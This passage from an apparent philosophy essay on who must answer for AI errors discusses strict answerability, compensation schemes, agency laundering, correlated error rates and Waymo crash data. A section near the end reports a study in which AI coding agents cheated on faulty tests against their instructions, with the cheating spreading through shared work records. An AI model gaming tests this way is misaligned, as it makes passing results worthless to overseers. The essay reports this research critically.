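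Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, makes a narrower argument about choices in which every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may do the best she can and still feel that she has failed someone. Danaher says we can cope with such choices in three ways: persuade ourselves that nothing was lost, hand the decision to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, as when a social media company pays people to look at disturbing posts so that the rest of us don't have to. A machine that cannot suffer could make the decision without anyone bearing that burden, provided we do not then insist on blaming whoever delegated it.

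The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not reduce responsibility for it. In his view, if a hospital's managers let a machine allocate the budget and something goes wrong, they are as responsible as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that delegation can create a real moral distance. Two farmers who disagree about a field may sensibly ask an arbitrator to divide it, and they are not to blame for where the line falls. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, whether or not they delegated it.

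However, the arbitrator, unlike the machine, is a person who can give reasons and take responsibility. Danaher also accepts that companies might abuse his argument to deny responsibility for harmful decisions. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice. He also suggests public insurance funds to compensate people for serious unexpected harm, though what victims are owed when nobody is to blame is a separate question.

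Thresholds raise a difficulty that Danaher discusses in connection with COMPAS, which is that designers who have to write a trade-off into a program can no longer pretend they aren't making one. A hospital that decides how many false alarms to accept for each missed heart attack has already made the tragic choice for thousands of patients, and the machine only carries it out. Danaher answers that designers could build systems that combine many considerations without revealing how they weigh them, and that this might sometimes be better for everyone's peace of mind. But then nobody could check whether the hospital had set its threshold correctly, so the hospital could not show that its errors were nobody's fault.

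## The view that someone must answer for every error even without blame

A hospital may be able to show that its threshold for flagging heart attacks was right and that nobody was to blame when its AI agents missed one. The patient's widow will still expect someone from the hospital to talk to her. On one view, she is right to expect this, because a justified error rate removes blame but leaves duties to each person the errors harm. The hospital can defend its threshold as within the tolerance level, but someone must still explain what happened, acknowledge the hospital's part in it and repair whatever can be repaired.

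### What the lorry driver owes

The usual starting point is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams noticed that the driver will feel differently from any bystander, however upset, because the driver killed the child. He called this feeling *agent-regret*. It includes a wish that one had acted otherwise, and it can be appropriate in someone who did nothing wrong. Other people will try to persuade the driver that he was not to blame, but they would think less of him if he needed no persuading.

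A duty to answer for a harm is different from a feeling, and Kiener argues for the duty with a principle he calls *strict answerability*. People must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. Everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the driver must answer to the parents even though he took every precaution. He may only need to tell them that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control.

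Kiener's argument builds on the work of the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it, even if we were justified in failing. Parents who had reason to take their children to the beach today, and didn't, have reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The lorry driver took precautions because he had reason to keep pedestrians safe, and that reason remains after a pedestrian has died despite them. The next best way to act on it includes facing the pedestrian's parents, who would rightly feel insulted if he didn't. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as a proof.

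David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so they must either still endorse their reason for acting or have grounds to change how they make such decisions. The driver had no reason to hit anyone and has nothing to change, so Shoemaker does not consider him answerable. David Enoch takes a position in between. He thinks the driver is not responsible just after the accident, but can *take* responsibility and ought to.

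### Why a threshold-setter has more to answer for

The driver could not have foreseen the accident, whereas the insurer's managers forecast 9,800 wrongful refusals at threshold A. They easily meet the two conditions for strict answerability, because their choice contributed to every refusal and an insurer is obliged to guard against refusing valid claims. They also meet Shoemaker's stricter condition, at least for the policy, since they endorse their reasons for choosing A and could revise those reasons. So someone who thinks the driver has nothing to answer for can still expect an answer from the managers.

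Agent-regret fits the managers less well than the driver. He wishes he had taken another road, but managers who believe that A is right do not wish they had chosen differently, and they will use the same threshold tomorrow. They can still be sorry about what happened to an honest claimant, but she has good reason to doubt their regret if it never leads them to look for a better model or a cheaper way of checking refusals.

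Unlike the driver, they cannot tell a claimant that the refusal of her claim was beyond their control if threshold B would have paid her. They owe her a fuller account of why they accepted some wrongful refusals, what in her file led to hers and how she can challenge it. They know in January roughly how many people will deserve such an account, so they can prepare to give it. An insurer that expected thousands of wrongful refusals and employed nobody to hear appeals would be at fault for that, even if it had chosen the best possible threshold.

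### Whether people can accept responsibility in advance

Strict answerability applies to a great many people. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog though nobody is at fault. Carol's software misclassified a brief clearing as safe conditions and sped up, and Dan, the owner, had fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both people must answer for it, because one person's contribution does not cancel another's. A real crash might also involve testers, designers and regulators. The result is an abundance of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap. Victims cannot realistically demand answers from everybody, but singling out a few seems arbitrary.

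The problem is easier to solve if someone volunteers to take responsibility. Kiener (2025) develops the idea that taking responsibility could be a *normative power*, an ability to change what we owe by declaring that we owe it, as when we make a promise. The main objection is that nobody can create responsibility from nothing. Kiener replies that, on his account, the people who step forward were already answerable. By stepping forward, they allow others to hold them answerable without acting arbitrarily.

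Autonomous weapons can behave in ways that even careful designers did not foresee. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think it would be unfair to *assign* responsibility for such behaviour to anyone, so they want designers, developers and commanders to accept it voluntarily before any harm occurs. They call this a *moral gambit*, because these people hope that nothing unforeseen will go wrong but agree to take responsibility if it does. Nobody may impose the gambit on them or treat it as part of their rank, and they must understand the system well and be free not to use it. Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for weapons meant not to kill, arguing that with lethal weapons it would be a gamble with other people's lives.

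The proposal is doubtful if accepting responsibility means accepting blame. Whether a commander deserves blame depends on whether she took proper care, and inviting blame does not change that. But agreeing to something can create new duties. If a commander promises to investigate each error, meet the families and make sure that they receive compensation, she then owes them these things. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a promise to answer for errors than as consent to be blamed for them.

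A promise to answer for every error is worth little if the organisation that makes it also decides whether it has kept it. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake and offered the family condolence payments, but it punished nobody. That could be right if the people involved had taken every reasonable precaution. But the armed forces had investigated themselves, so the relatives had little reason to trust the conclusion.

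The insurer does not need a gambit for most of its errors, because the managers have already predicted them. A gambit would be useful for surprises, such as a software fault that doubled the number of refusals overnight. The managers could agree beforehand to find and repay everyone affected, without waiting for an inquiry into who caused the fault.

### Who should pay

Keating (2005) argues in *Pricelessness and Life* that people who carry on a risky activity must be able to justify its burdens and benefits to those who bear the burdens. He discusses the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's example of the road tunnel under Mont Blanc. Its planners expected about one man to die for every kilometre they built, and went ahead because the tunnel would shorten the journey from Rome to Paris. Keating agrees that societies must sometimes trade safety for other goods, but denies that market prices should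 determine how. He thinks it is fair to put people's lives in significant danger only for something comparably valuable.

Elsewhere he also concludes that those who profit from an activity should compensate the victims of accidents that predictably come with it, even if nobody was careless. Lawyers call this *enterprise liability*. A company can plan for such accidents and spread their cost among the people who benefit from its business. Without compensation, a victim has to bear a sudden loss alone, and so pays for benefits that go to other people.

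The insurer could afford to follow this principle. If every claim is for $5,000, repaying all 9,800 people would cost $49 million, or $50 for each honest claimant. Threshold A saves each honest claimant about $92 by stopping fraud, so they would still be about $42 better off than with no checks. At threshold B, they would be about $61 better off after its victims were repaid. B would therefore remain the better policy, but under either threshold a few people would no longer lose money so that everyone else could save.

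Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggest that all users of self-driving cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. They argue that two people who own the same model and drive the same distance take the same risk, and only luck determines whose car hits a pedestrian, so it would be unfair to make the unlucky owner pay for everything. If a million owners had ten fatal crashes a year and each crash cost $3 million, each owner would pay $30 a year. They also worry that manufacturers who had to pay for every crash might stop developing cars that would save lives overall.

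The two proposals may cost users about the same, because a manufacturer that has to pay for crashes will raise its prices. But they give different people a reason to prevent crashes. A manufacturer that pays for every error has a reason to reduce errors by improving the software, which owners cannot do. The argument from luck also does not justify making users pay for a bad threshold that somebody else chose. The argument is most persuasive for the errors that remain after the manufacturer has done everything it should.

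### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

If a policy was fair to everybody beforehand, it may seem that nobody owes its victims anything. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, thinks this is a serious problem for *ex ante* contractualism. He imagines ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly. Over a lifetime, each has a one in a million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft debris. The debris injures roughly ten of them, including Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm.

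Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for such an injury. The people who benefit from air travel could pay that amount to each injured person, or pay 50 cents to everyone at risk. Both plans would cost about $5 million, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Someone who judges the plans only by that value has no reason to prefer the first, and should prefer the second if it pays everyone a dollar instead. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already been paid and that nobody owes him anything more.

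One might reply that sensible people prefer protection against disaster to a little extra cash. Endörfer answers that we could offer them more. Most people would give up their claim to compensation for some amount, perhaps $10,000, and Jeb would still be badly off. Paying everyone $10,000 would cost $100 billion, but contractualists cannot object to the total if enough people share it that no one pays much.

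Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help Jeb, whatever they agreed to beforehand. Endörfer sees a dilemma here. If the duty only requires taking Jeb to hospital, the theory is still callous. If it requires as much help as $500,000 would buy, the *ex post* version could permit flying by relying on the same duty, and the *ex ante* version would lose its main advantage, that it forbids less. But the second half shows only that the two versions would agree about flying, not that the *ex ante* version is false. Its supporters could add that refusing to help Jeb is a new act, which someone would have to justify to him after the accident.

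An insurer that tells an honest claimant that her lower premium was her compensation is offering her something like the 50-cent plan. The insurer would treat her better by repaying her in full, which would also avoid the absurd result that the *ex post* version forbids all fraud checks. Prompt repayment with interest removes most of her complaint and makes the checks much easier to justify to her.

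Compensation doesn't make everything permissible. As Endörfer points out, nobody may fire a revolver at a stranger's legs and then pay for the injuries. He also notes that people can object to stigma and discrimination even when no further harm follows. A claimant the agents treated as a fraudster has a similar objection, and money alone does not answer it. The insurer should also correct her record and notify anyone it told about its suspicion.

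### The polio vaccine that sometimes caused polio

The United States once had a policy of this kind, with known victims and a compensation scheme. Polio struck nearly 58,000 Americans in 1952, before there was a vaccine. From the early 1960s the country relied mainly on an oral vaccine made from live, weakened virus. It was cheap and easy to give, but in rare cases the virus regained its strength and paralysed the person who had swallowed it or someone close to them. This happened about once for every 2.4 million doses distributed. Between 1980 and 1999 the vaccine paralysed 154 people, or about eight a year. Officials could predict fairly well how many people would be paralysed, but not which ones.

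In 1986 Congress passed a law creating a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines, which began in 1988. Injured people do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the law also covers people who caught polio from somebody else's vaccine. A tax on each dose pays for new injuries. The tax on polio vaccine was at first 29 cents a dose. One case of paralysis was expected for every 2.4 million doses, so the tax raised about $700,000 per expected case. This is close to what Keating recommends, since everyone who benefited from the vaccine paid a little towards the cost of its predictable harm.

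The programme did not settle how long the country should keep using the oral vaccine. While wild polio was common, the vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused, which is a strong justification because the harms on both sides were of the same kind. But nobody had caught wild polio from an outbreak within the country since 1979, and the injected vaccine, made from killed virus, could not cause the disease. Regulators licensed an improved injected vaccine in 1987. Officials kept using the oral vaccine for some time because it protected better against the spread of virus from abroad. In 1997 they switched to a schedule of both vaccines, and in 2000 they stopped using the oral one.

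Each extra year with the oral vaccine meant about eight more cases of paralysis. Whether anyone deserves blame for those cases depends on whether the vaccine should have been replaced sooner, and reasonable people could disagree about that. The victims had a claim to compensation either way, which is the main practical advantage of separating repair from blame. But a working compensation scheme may make it easier to put off replacing a policy that has become hard to justify.

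### What Europe's new liability rules leave out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI systems, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity would make the defect excessively difficult to prove.

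The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it will not help an honest claimant who has lost only her payout. She would have to sue the insurer under her policy. The directive also does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves, or free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies mainly to those who make and supply products, so it will usually not apply to a hospital that buys its agents and chooses a threshold within the permitted range.

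The European directive has an even larger gap as a form of strict answerability, because it compensates victims only if the product was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Suppose that a system misses one heart attack in a hundred, that its manufacturer said so openly and that no other system does better. A court might well find that the product is not defective, and the directive would then give nothing to the family of a patient whose heart attack the system missed. The American vaccine programme, by contrast, pays people even when the vaccine that injured them was properly made.

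### When the victim never finds out or nobody can repair the harm

A duty to answer seems to depend on somebody asking. Kiener thinks that even parents who already know every fact about the accident are entitled to hear the explanation from the driver. But a family that doesn't know an error occurred can't ask about it. If a hospital's agents miss a heart attack, the family and the hospital may both believe that nobody could have saved the patient. An honest insurance claimant, by contrast, knows that she was telling the truth, so she can see that the insurer was wrong to refuse her claim even when the insurer can't.

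An organisation should not be able to reduce what it owes by keeping people ignorant. Anyone who accepts that someone must answer for every error should therefore also accept a duty to look for errors and tell the people affected. The insurer could do this cheaply. Its agents refuse 27,800 claims at threshold A, and human adjusters could examine them all for $2.78 million, at $100 each. If the adjusters recognised half of the honest claims, they would find 4,900 people to whom the insurer owed a total of $24.5 million. Examining the claims before refusing them would be better still, because it would spare those people the delay and the accusation.

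The insurer would still not know who the other 4,900 were. If it could not tell any of the honest claimants from the fraudsters and shared the $49 million equally among everyone refused, each would get about $1,760, and nearly two-thirds of the money would go to fraudsters. It can publish its estimate of the number of wrongful refusals, keep its appeals process open and stop treating an unsuccessful appeal as proof of fraud. These steps are worthwhile, but they answer people only as a group, and on this view each person is owed an answer.

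In *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, Keating observes that American courts generally do not award damages for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Relatives can claim mainly for their own losses. As a result, it can cost less to kill someone than to injure them badly, so the threat of damages is weakest for the most serious harm. Keating concludes that compensation is not enough and that regulators must also set safety standards in advance that are stricter than cost-benefit analysis would require.

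The same reasoning applies to an army whose AI agents select targets. If a mistaken strike kills a man, the army can explain the mistake to his family and pay them, but it can do nothing for him. It had to meet its obligations to him before the strike, by demanding stronger evidence and allowing enough time to check it. If it failed to do that, he was a victim of its carelessness, and paying his family does not remove the blame.

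## Which errors the chosen threshold causes and how far they can be foreseen

An army that has killed the wrong man might say that he would have died under any workable rule, or that nobody could have known how often its system made mistakes. The insurer's managers can offer similar excuses. Whether these excuses hold depends on which errors the chosen threshold caused and how well the army or the managers could have predicted them.

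### The refusals that depend on choosing A

Since A refuses everyone whom B would refuse, we can sort the errors by whether they depend on the choice between the two.

| | Under either threshold | Only under A | Only under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,960 | 7,840 | 0 |
| Missed frauds | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

Choosing A costs 7,840 honest people their payouts and stops 4,000 more frauds, but 3,960 errors happen under either threshold.

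Choosing A over B made no difference to any one of the 1,960, because the managers would also have refused her under B. That is a poor excuse for refusing her. If two people separately poison a man's tea and either dose would have killed him, neither can escape responsibility by pointing to the other. The managers' position is worse, because B would also have been their own policy. Other changes, such as a better model, might have saved her payout.

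### What to compare the threshold with

The number of errors that depend on A therefore varies with the alternative. Suppose that human adjusters used to refuse 1.5% of honest claims, or 14,700 a year, and that the agents would refuse only 3,000 of those claimants. Suppose also that a better model could catch as many frauds as A while refusing 3,920 honest people, of whom A also refuses 3,500. Finally, suppose that adjusters who checked every refusal under A would approve half of the honest claims.

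| A compared with | Wrongful refusals either way | Wrongful refusals only under A | Wrongful refusals that A avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying every claim | 0 | 9,800 | 0 |
| Threshold B | 1,960 | 7,840 | 0 |
| Human adjusters | 3,000 | 6,800 | 11,700 |
| A better model | 3,500 | 6,300 | 420 |
| A with a second check | 4,900 | 4,900 | 0 |

With threshold A, the agents wrongly refuse 4,900 fewer people than the adjusters did and 7,840 more than they would with B. The comparison with the adjusters is the right one for deciding whether to replace them, but it cannot justify choosing A over B, because with either threshold the agents refuse fewer honest people than the adjusters did.

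We should judge whether the managers are to blame by comparing A with the best option they could reasonably have taken. Nobody is at fault for failing to use a model that doesn't exist, or a check that costs far more than the harm it prevents. The best reasonable option can change over time. If the better model goes on sale next year at a modest price, the managers may be to blame for 6,300 refusals next year that they could not have avoided this year. The old adjusters' record also becomes less relevant each year after the company lets them go.

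### Fewer people hurt, but not the same people

The row for human adjusters also shows that a policy can harm fewer people overall and still harm thousands who would otherwise have been safe. Driverless cars are a real example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone (82% fewer) and 55 fewer that caused serious injury or death (95% fewer). These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

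Independent research supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

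The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. The institute's full study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

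Waymo (2026) said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Nobody can identify these people, because 841 is the difference between about 1,023 expected crashes and about 182 actual ones. If human drivers would have had all 182 anyway, Waymo prevented 841 crashes and added none. If they would have had none of the 182, Waymo prevented all 1,023 expected crashes but added 182 others. The second possibility is probably closer to the truth, because a crash depends on exactly where two vehicles are at a particular second, and changing the driver changes that.

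Most people hurt in a crash with a Waymo car could therefore say that they would probably have been unharmed if a human had been driving, but this does not show that Waymo wronged them. There were 7 pedestrian injury crashes where 93 were expected, and 9 cyclist injury crashes where 65 were expected. No type of crash in Waymo's table was more common than expected. If each person's risk fell, *ex ante* contractualists would say that nobody could reasonably have rejected the cars. Someone who was hurt may still be owed an explanation and compensation.

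The verdict could change if the new risks fell on a particular group. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 1,000 people used to be killed, 150 of them pedestrians, 500 would now be killed, 300 of them pedestrians. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin that saving lives overall may be unethical if one group becomes safer at another's expense.

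Any policy that harms anyone disproportionately affects the group of people it harms, so this objection needs a limit. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) requires us to identify the protected groups in advance. Pedestrians meet that condition, as do claimants with unusual records once the insurer knows about them, but "everyone whom the agents wrongly refused" does not.

People also disagree about whether human drivers are the right standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road safety offices complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the same research under a headline that called the human standard "way too low". Both can be right, because the human record helps to show whether the taxis make streets safer, but not whether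 Waymo could have prevented a particular crash at a reasonable cost.

### When several people could have prevented the same error

The managers who set the insurer's threshold, the outside company that built the model and the executive who decided not to pay for a second check could each have reduced the errors. Going by the table of baselines, a different threshold would have spared 7,840 honest claimants, a better model 6,300 and a second check 4,900. These figures add up to 19,040, nearly twice the number of wrongful refusals. Some refusals could have been prevented in two or three of these ways, so the errors cannot be divided up among the managers, the company and the executive.

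In the opposite case, the agents would have paid a claim only if the insurer had both bought the better model and raised the threshold. The executive who refused to pay for the model and the managers who chose A could then each truthfully say that changing their own decision would not have been enough. If that excused them, nobody would be responsible for a refusal that they could easily have prevented together.

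*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) calls this the problem of many hands. It is one of four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, first described in 1996. The others are treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. A known error rate makes it especially tempting to excuse errors as unavoidable. The fact that every system makes some mistakes does not show that the insurer had to accept 9,800 of them.

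One solution is to ask whether each person did their own job. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, use the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of what a task involves. People with a task must make sure some process will achieve the result, check from time to time that it still works, and change it if it doesn't. Some people must also supervise others. Designers have a further duty to build systems that let users meet their obligations.

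By this standard, the model's maker should measure both kinds of error and tell the insurer about any group for which the model works badly. The managers cannot do their job if the maker supplies only an accuracy figure. The executive should pay for checks that cost little compared with the harm they prevent. The managers should choose a threshold that suits the model and budget they have. If they have no money for a second check, they cannot defend A by assuming that somebody will correct its mistakes.

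Sattlegger and colleagues apply their account to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The government used a self-learning system to flag risky applications, based partly on income and citizenship, which led to unfounded fraud investigations. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature, with no means of redress. The government eventually resigned. A higher threshold for suspicion would have exposed fewer honest families to investigation, but it would not have changed the rules that made a missing signature so costly, for which other people were responsible.

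### Letting the system take the blame

People can also use a machine to hide a responsibility that is clearly theirs. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with mixing illegal money into honest income. On their definition, someone launders their agency when all of the following are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
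2. They give another person, body or process a causal role in it.
3. They present that process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far they themselves are causing the results.
5. They therefore fail to account adequately for events that they are responsible for.

Their example is a university department head who wants to abolish a subject. He appoints a committee of people he knows share his view, and when colleagues object, he says the committee decided. Another head might expect the same result but leave the decision to a committee because she believes in democratic government. Only the first has laundered his agency, because the second has given a true account of what she did.

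Suppose an insurer writes to an honest claimant that its AI system has assessed her claim and found it invalid. If the insurer does not mention that managers chose the threshold, expecting about a third of the refusals to be wrong, it is laundering its agency by presenting their decision as a neutral finding. Another insurer with the same agents and threshold would refuse the same people, but it would not be laundering its agency if it explained who chose the threshold, why, and how to appeal.

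Rubel and colleagues think Facebook did this in 2017, after ProPublica reporters found that its automated system let advertisers target users with antisemitic interests and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. A senior executive said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept this but point out that Facebook wanted to sell advertising while employing as few people as possible to monitor it. The insurer could not even claim that its errors were unanticipated, because it had measured them.

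In 2018, Jeroen van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a way to make sure in advance that someone can answer for what a machine does. Their *tracing condition*, one of two requirements for meaningful human control over an autonomous system, requires that the system's results be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. We blame drunk drivers for their crashes for a similar reason.

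A manager who has read the test results and knows that claimants may blame her meets the condition. An office worker who inherits a default setting without knowing what it does fails to meet it. Even in a company full of experts, nobody may meet it if the engineers understand the model but not its effect on claimants, and the managers understand only the claimants. This differs from agency laundering, which hides a responsible person, because here no single person understands enough. The insurer should then train someone to understand both the model and its effect on claimants before it uses the agents. Meeting the condition shows only that a person can answer for the errors, not that they are to blame.

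### Whether AI agents have a stable error rate

A manager can understand a system's effects only if its tests reliably predict what it will do. If agents make 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, we should expect 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation (roughly how far the total usually differs from the average) is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total will fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time.

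Now suppose the decisions come in 100 blocks of 100, and each block has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision in it wrong. A block might be all the claims that arrive on one type of form. Each decision still has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the expected number of errors is still 100, but the standard deviation is now about 100. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) of no errors and an 8% chance of at least 300.

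Most real systems probably fall between these extremes. If each block contains m decisions and errors within a block have correlation ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With blocks of 100, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 33.

A good test result is much less reassuring when errors are correlated. If the insurer tests 10,000 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate is very probably below 0.03%, provided that errors are independent. If the claims fall into blocks of 100 that succeed or fail together, the insurer has really tested only 100 blocks, and it can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Managers who assumed independence could honestly believe in a limit on the error rate a hundred times lower than the one the test supported.

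Cars that share software can produce errors of this kind. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on a freeway on 5 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state then banned the company's cars from its freeways, citing repeated incursions into construction zones despite corrective action. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions near the construction site. It later recalled all 4,488 of its cars over problems with closed lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

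Three human drivers might also have followed each other into the closure, but it would be strange to conclude that every driver in the company's cities had the same fault. Shared software can put the same fault in every car, but one successful update can also correct them all. No one could have predicted these incidents from Waymo's impressive comparison with human drivers, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

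### Success once and success every time

A model may handle the same case differently from one attempt to the next, even if it has no fault that affects many cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four versions correctly on all four tries for only 85.8% of the groups.

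The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered a question correctly on all 16 tries about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did so 92.4% of the time, because it failed a few questions nearly every time and was very dependable on the rest. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

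An insurer could catch many of the unstable errors by having its agents examine each claim several times and pass it to an adjuster whenever the results disagreed. Repeating the examination would not help a claimant whose file the agents misread the same way every time.

A second model might not help her either. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same version of a question. For one question about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, but only 11 across the other three versions combined. Multiplying two models' error rates together could therefore greatly underestimate how often both would be wrong. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their figures are not error rates for everyday work, but they do show that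 models with good scores on single tries can differ greatly in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points below it when every answer had to be right.

### Errors that spread from one agent to another

The managers might also test agents one at a time and then use them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows why this is risky. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade it to cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test.

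When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents that used the same model into teams with a shared record of each other's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated.

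He also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents cheating after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test and 30% when they didn't.

We cannot infer from these results how often an insurer's agents would break its rules, because all the tasks involved programming and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

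Still, the same model with the same instructions went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating because of what was in a shared record. The error rate in such a case depends on the whole arrangement, including the records and checks, and not on the agent alone. Suppose one of the insurer's agents started refusing claims without reading the attached documents, and an automatic check accepted its work. If the other agents could see this, the managers would have little reason to trust an error rate they had measured on agents working separately.

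### When the measured rate was wrong

Suppose the rate of wrongful refusals at threshold A is 1% in tests but 3% in use. The agents refuse 29,400 honest people, when the managers had expected them to refuse 9,800. The managers caused the other 19,600 refusals too, and owe those people repayment and an explanation just as much as they owe the first 9,800. Whether the managers are also to blame for the additional refusals depends on whether they should have known that the rate would be higher in use.

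The mistake also affects the first 9,800 refusals, because the managers accepted them as part of a trade-off that did not exist. Based on the test results, they could defend choosing A over B if they thought a missed fraud was about twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. But if B still refuses only 1,960 honest people, A refuses 27,440 more to catch the same 4,000 extra frauds. A missed fraud would have to be nearly seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify that. Choosing A was still a mistake even if the managers had good evidence for the 1% figure, though they may then have an excuse.

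Managers need better evidence when more is at stake. Sattlegger and colleagues cite van den Hoven's principle that officials should rely on a system only after an inquiry whose cost is proportional to the harm expected if the system proves inadequate. If each claim is for $5,000, the 19,600 unexpected refusals cost honest people $98 million, so managers could hardly complain that a realistic test costing $1 million was too expensive. The test should also resemble the intended use. If managers knew that the agents would work in teams, or that claims would arrive in related batches, a test that ignored this would not excuse them.

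The duty to find out continues after the agents start work. At a 1% error rate the agents would refuse 27,800 claims a year. At 3% they would refuse 47,400 if they caught the same number of frauds, and a 70% rise would be hard to miss. The managers could also ask adjusters to examine 100 random refusals for $10,000. If adjusters recognise half of the honest claims they see, they should find about 18 when the rate is 1% and about 31 when it is 3%, a difference that would rarely be due to chance. Managers might reasonably not know about the problem in the first week, but they would have no excuse by the end of the year.

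Waymo's problems with school buses show how such an excuse can weaken over time. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the American road safety regulator began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo car failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars were now better than human drivers in this situation. Austin's school district told the regulator that five more incidents happened that month after the update, and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving.

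According to preliminary findings by the NTSB, the federal accident investigation board, another Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up pupils on 12 January 2026 (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). That November the regulator began to examine whether the update had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). The regulator said most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

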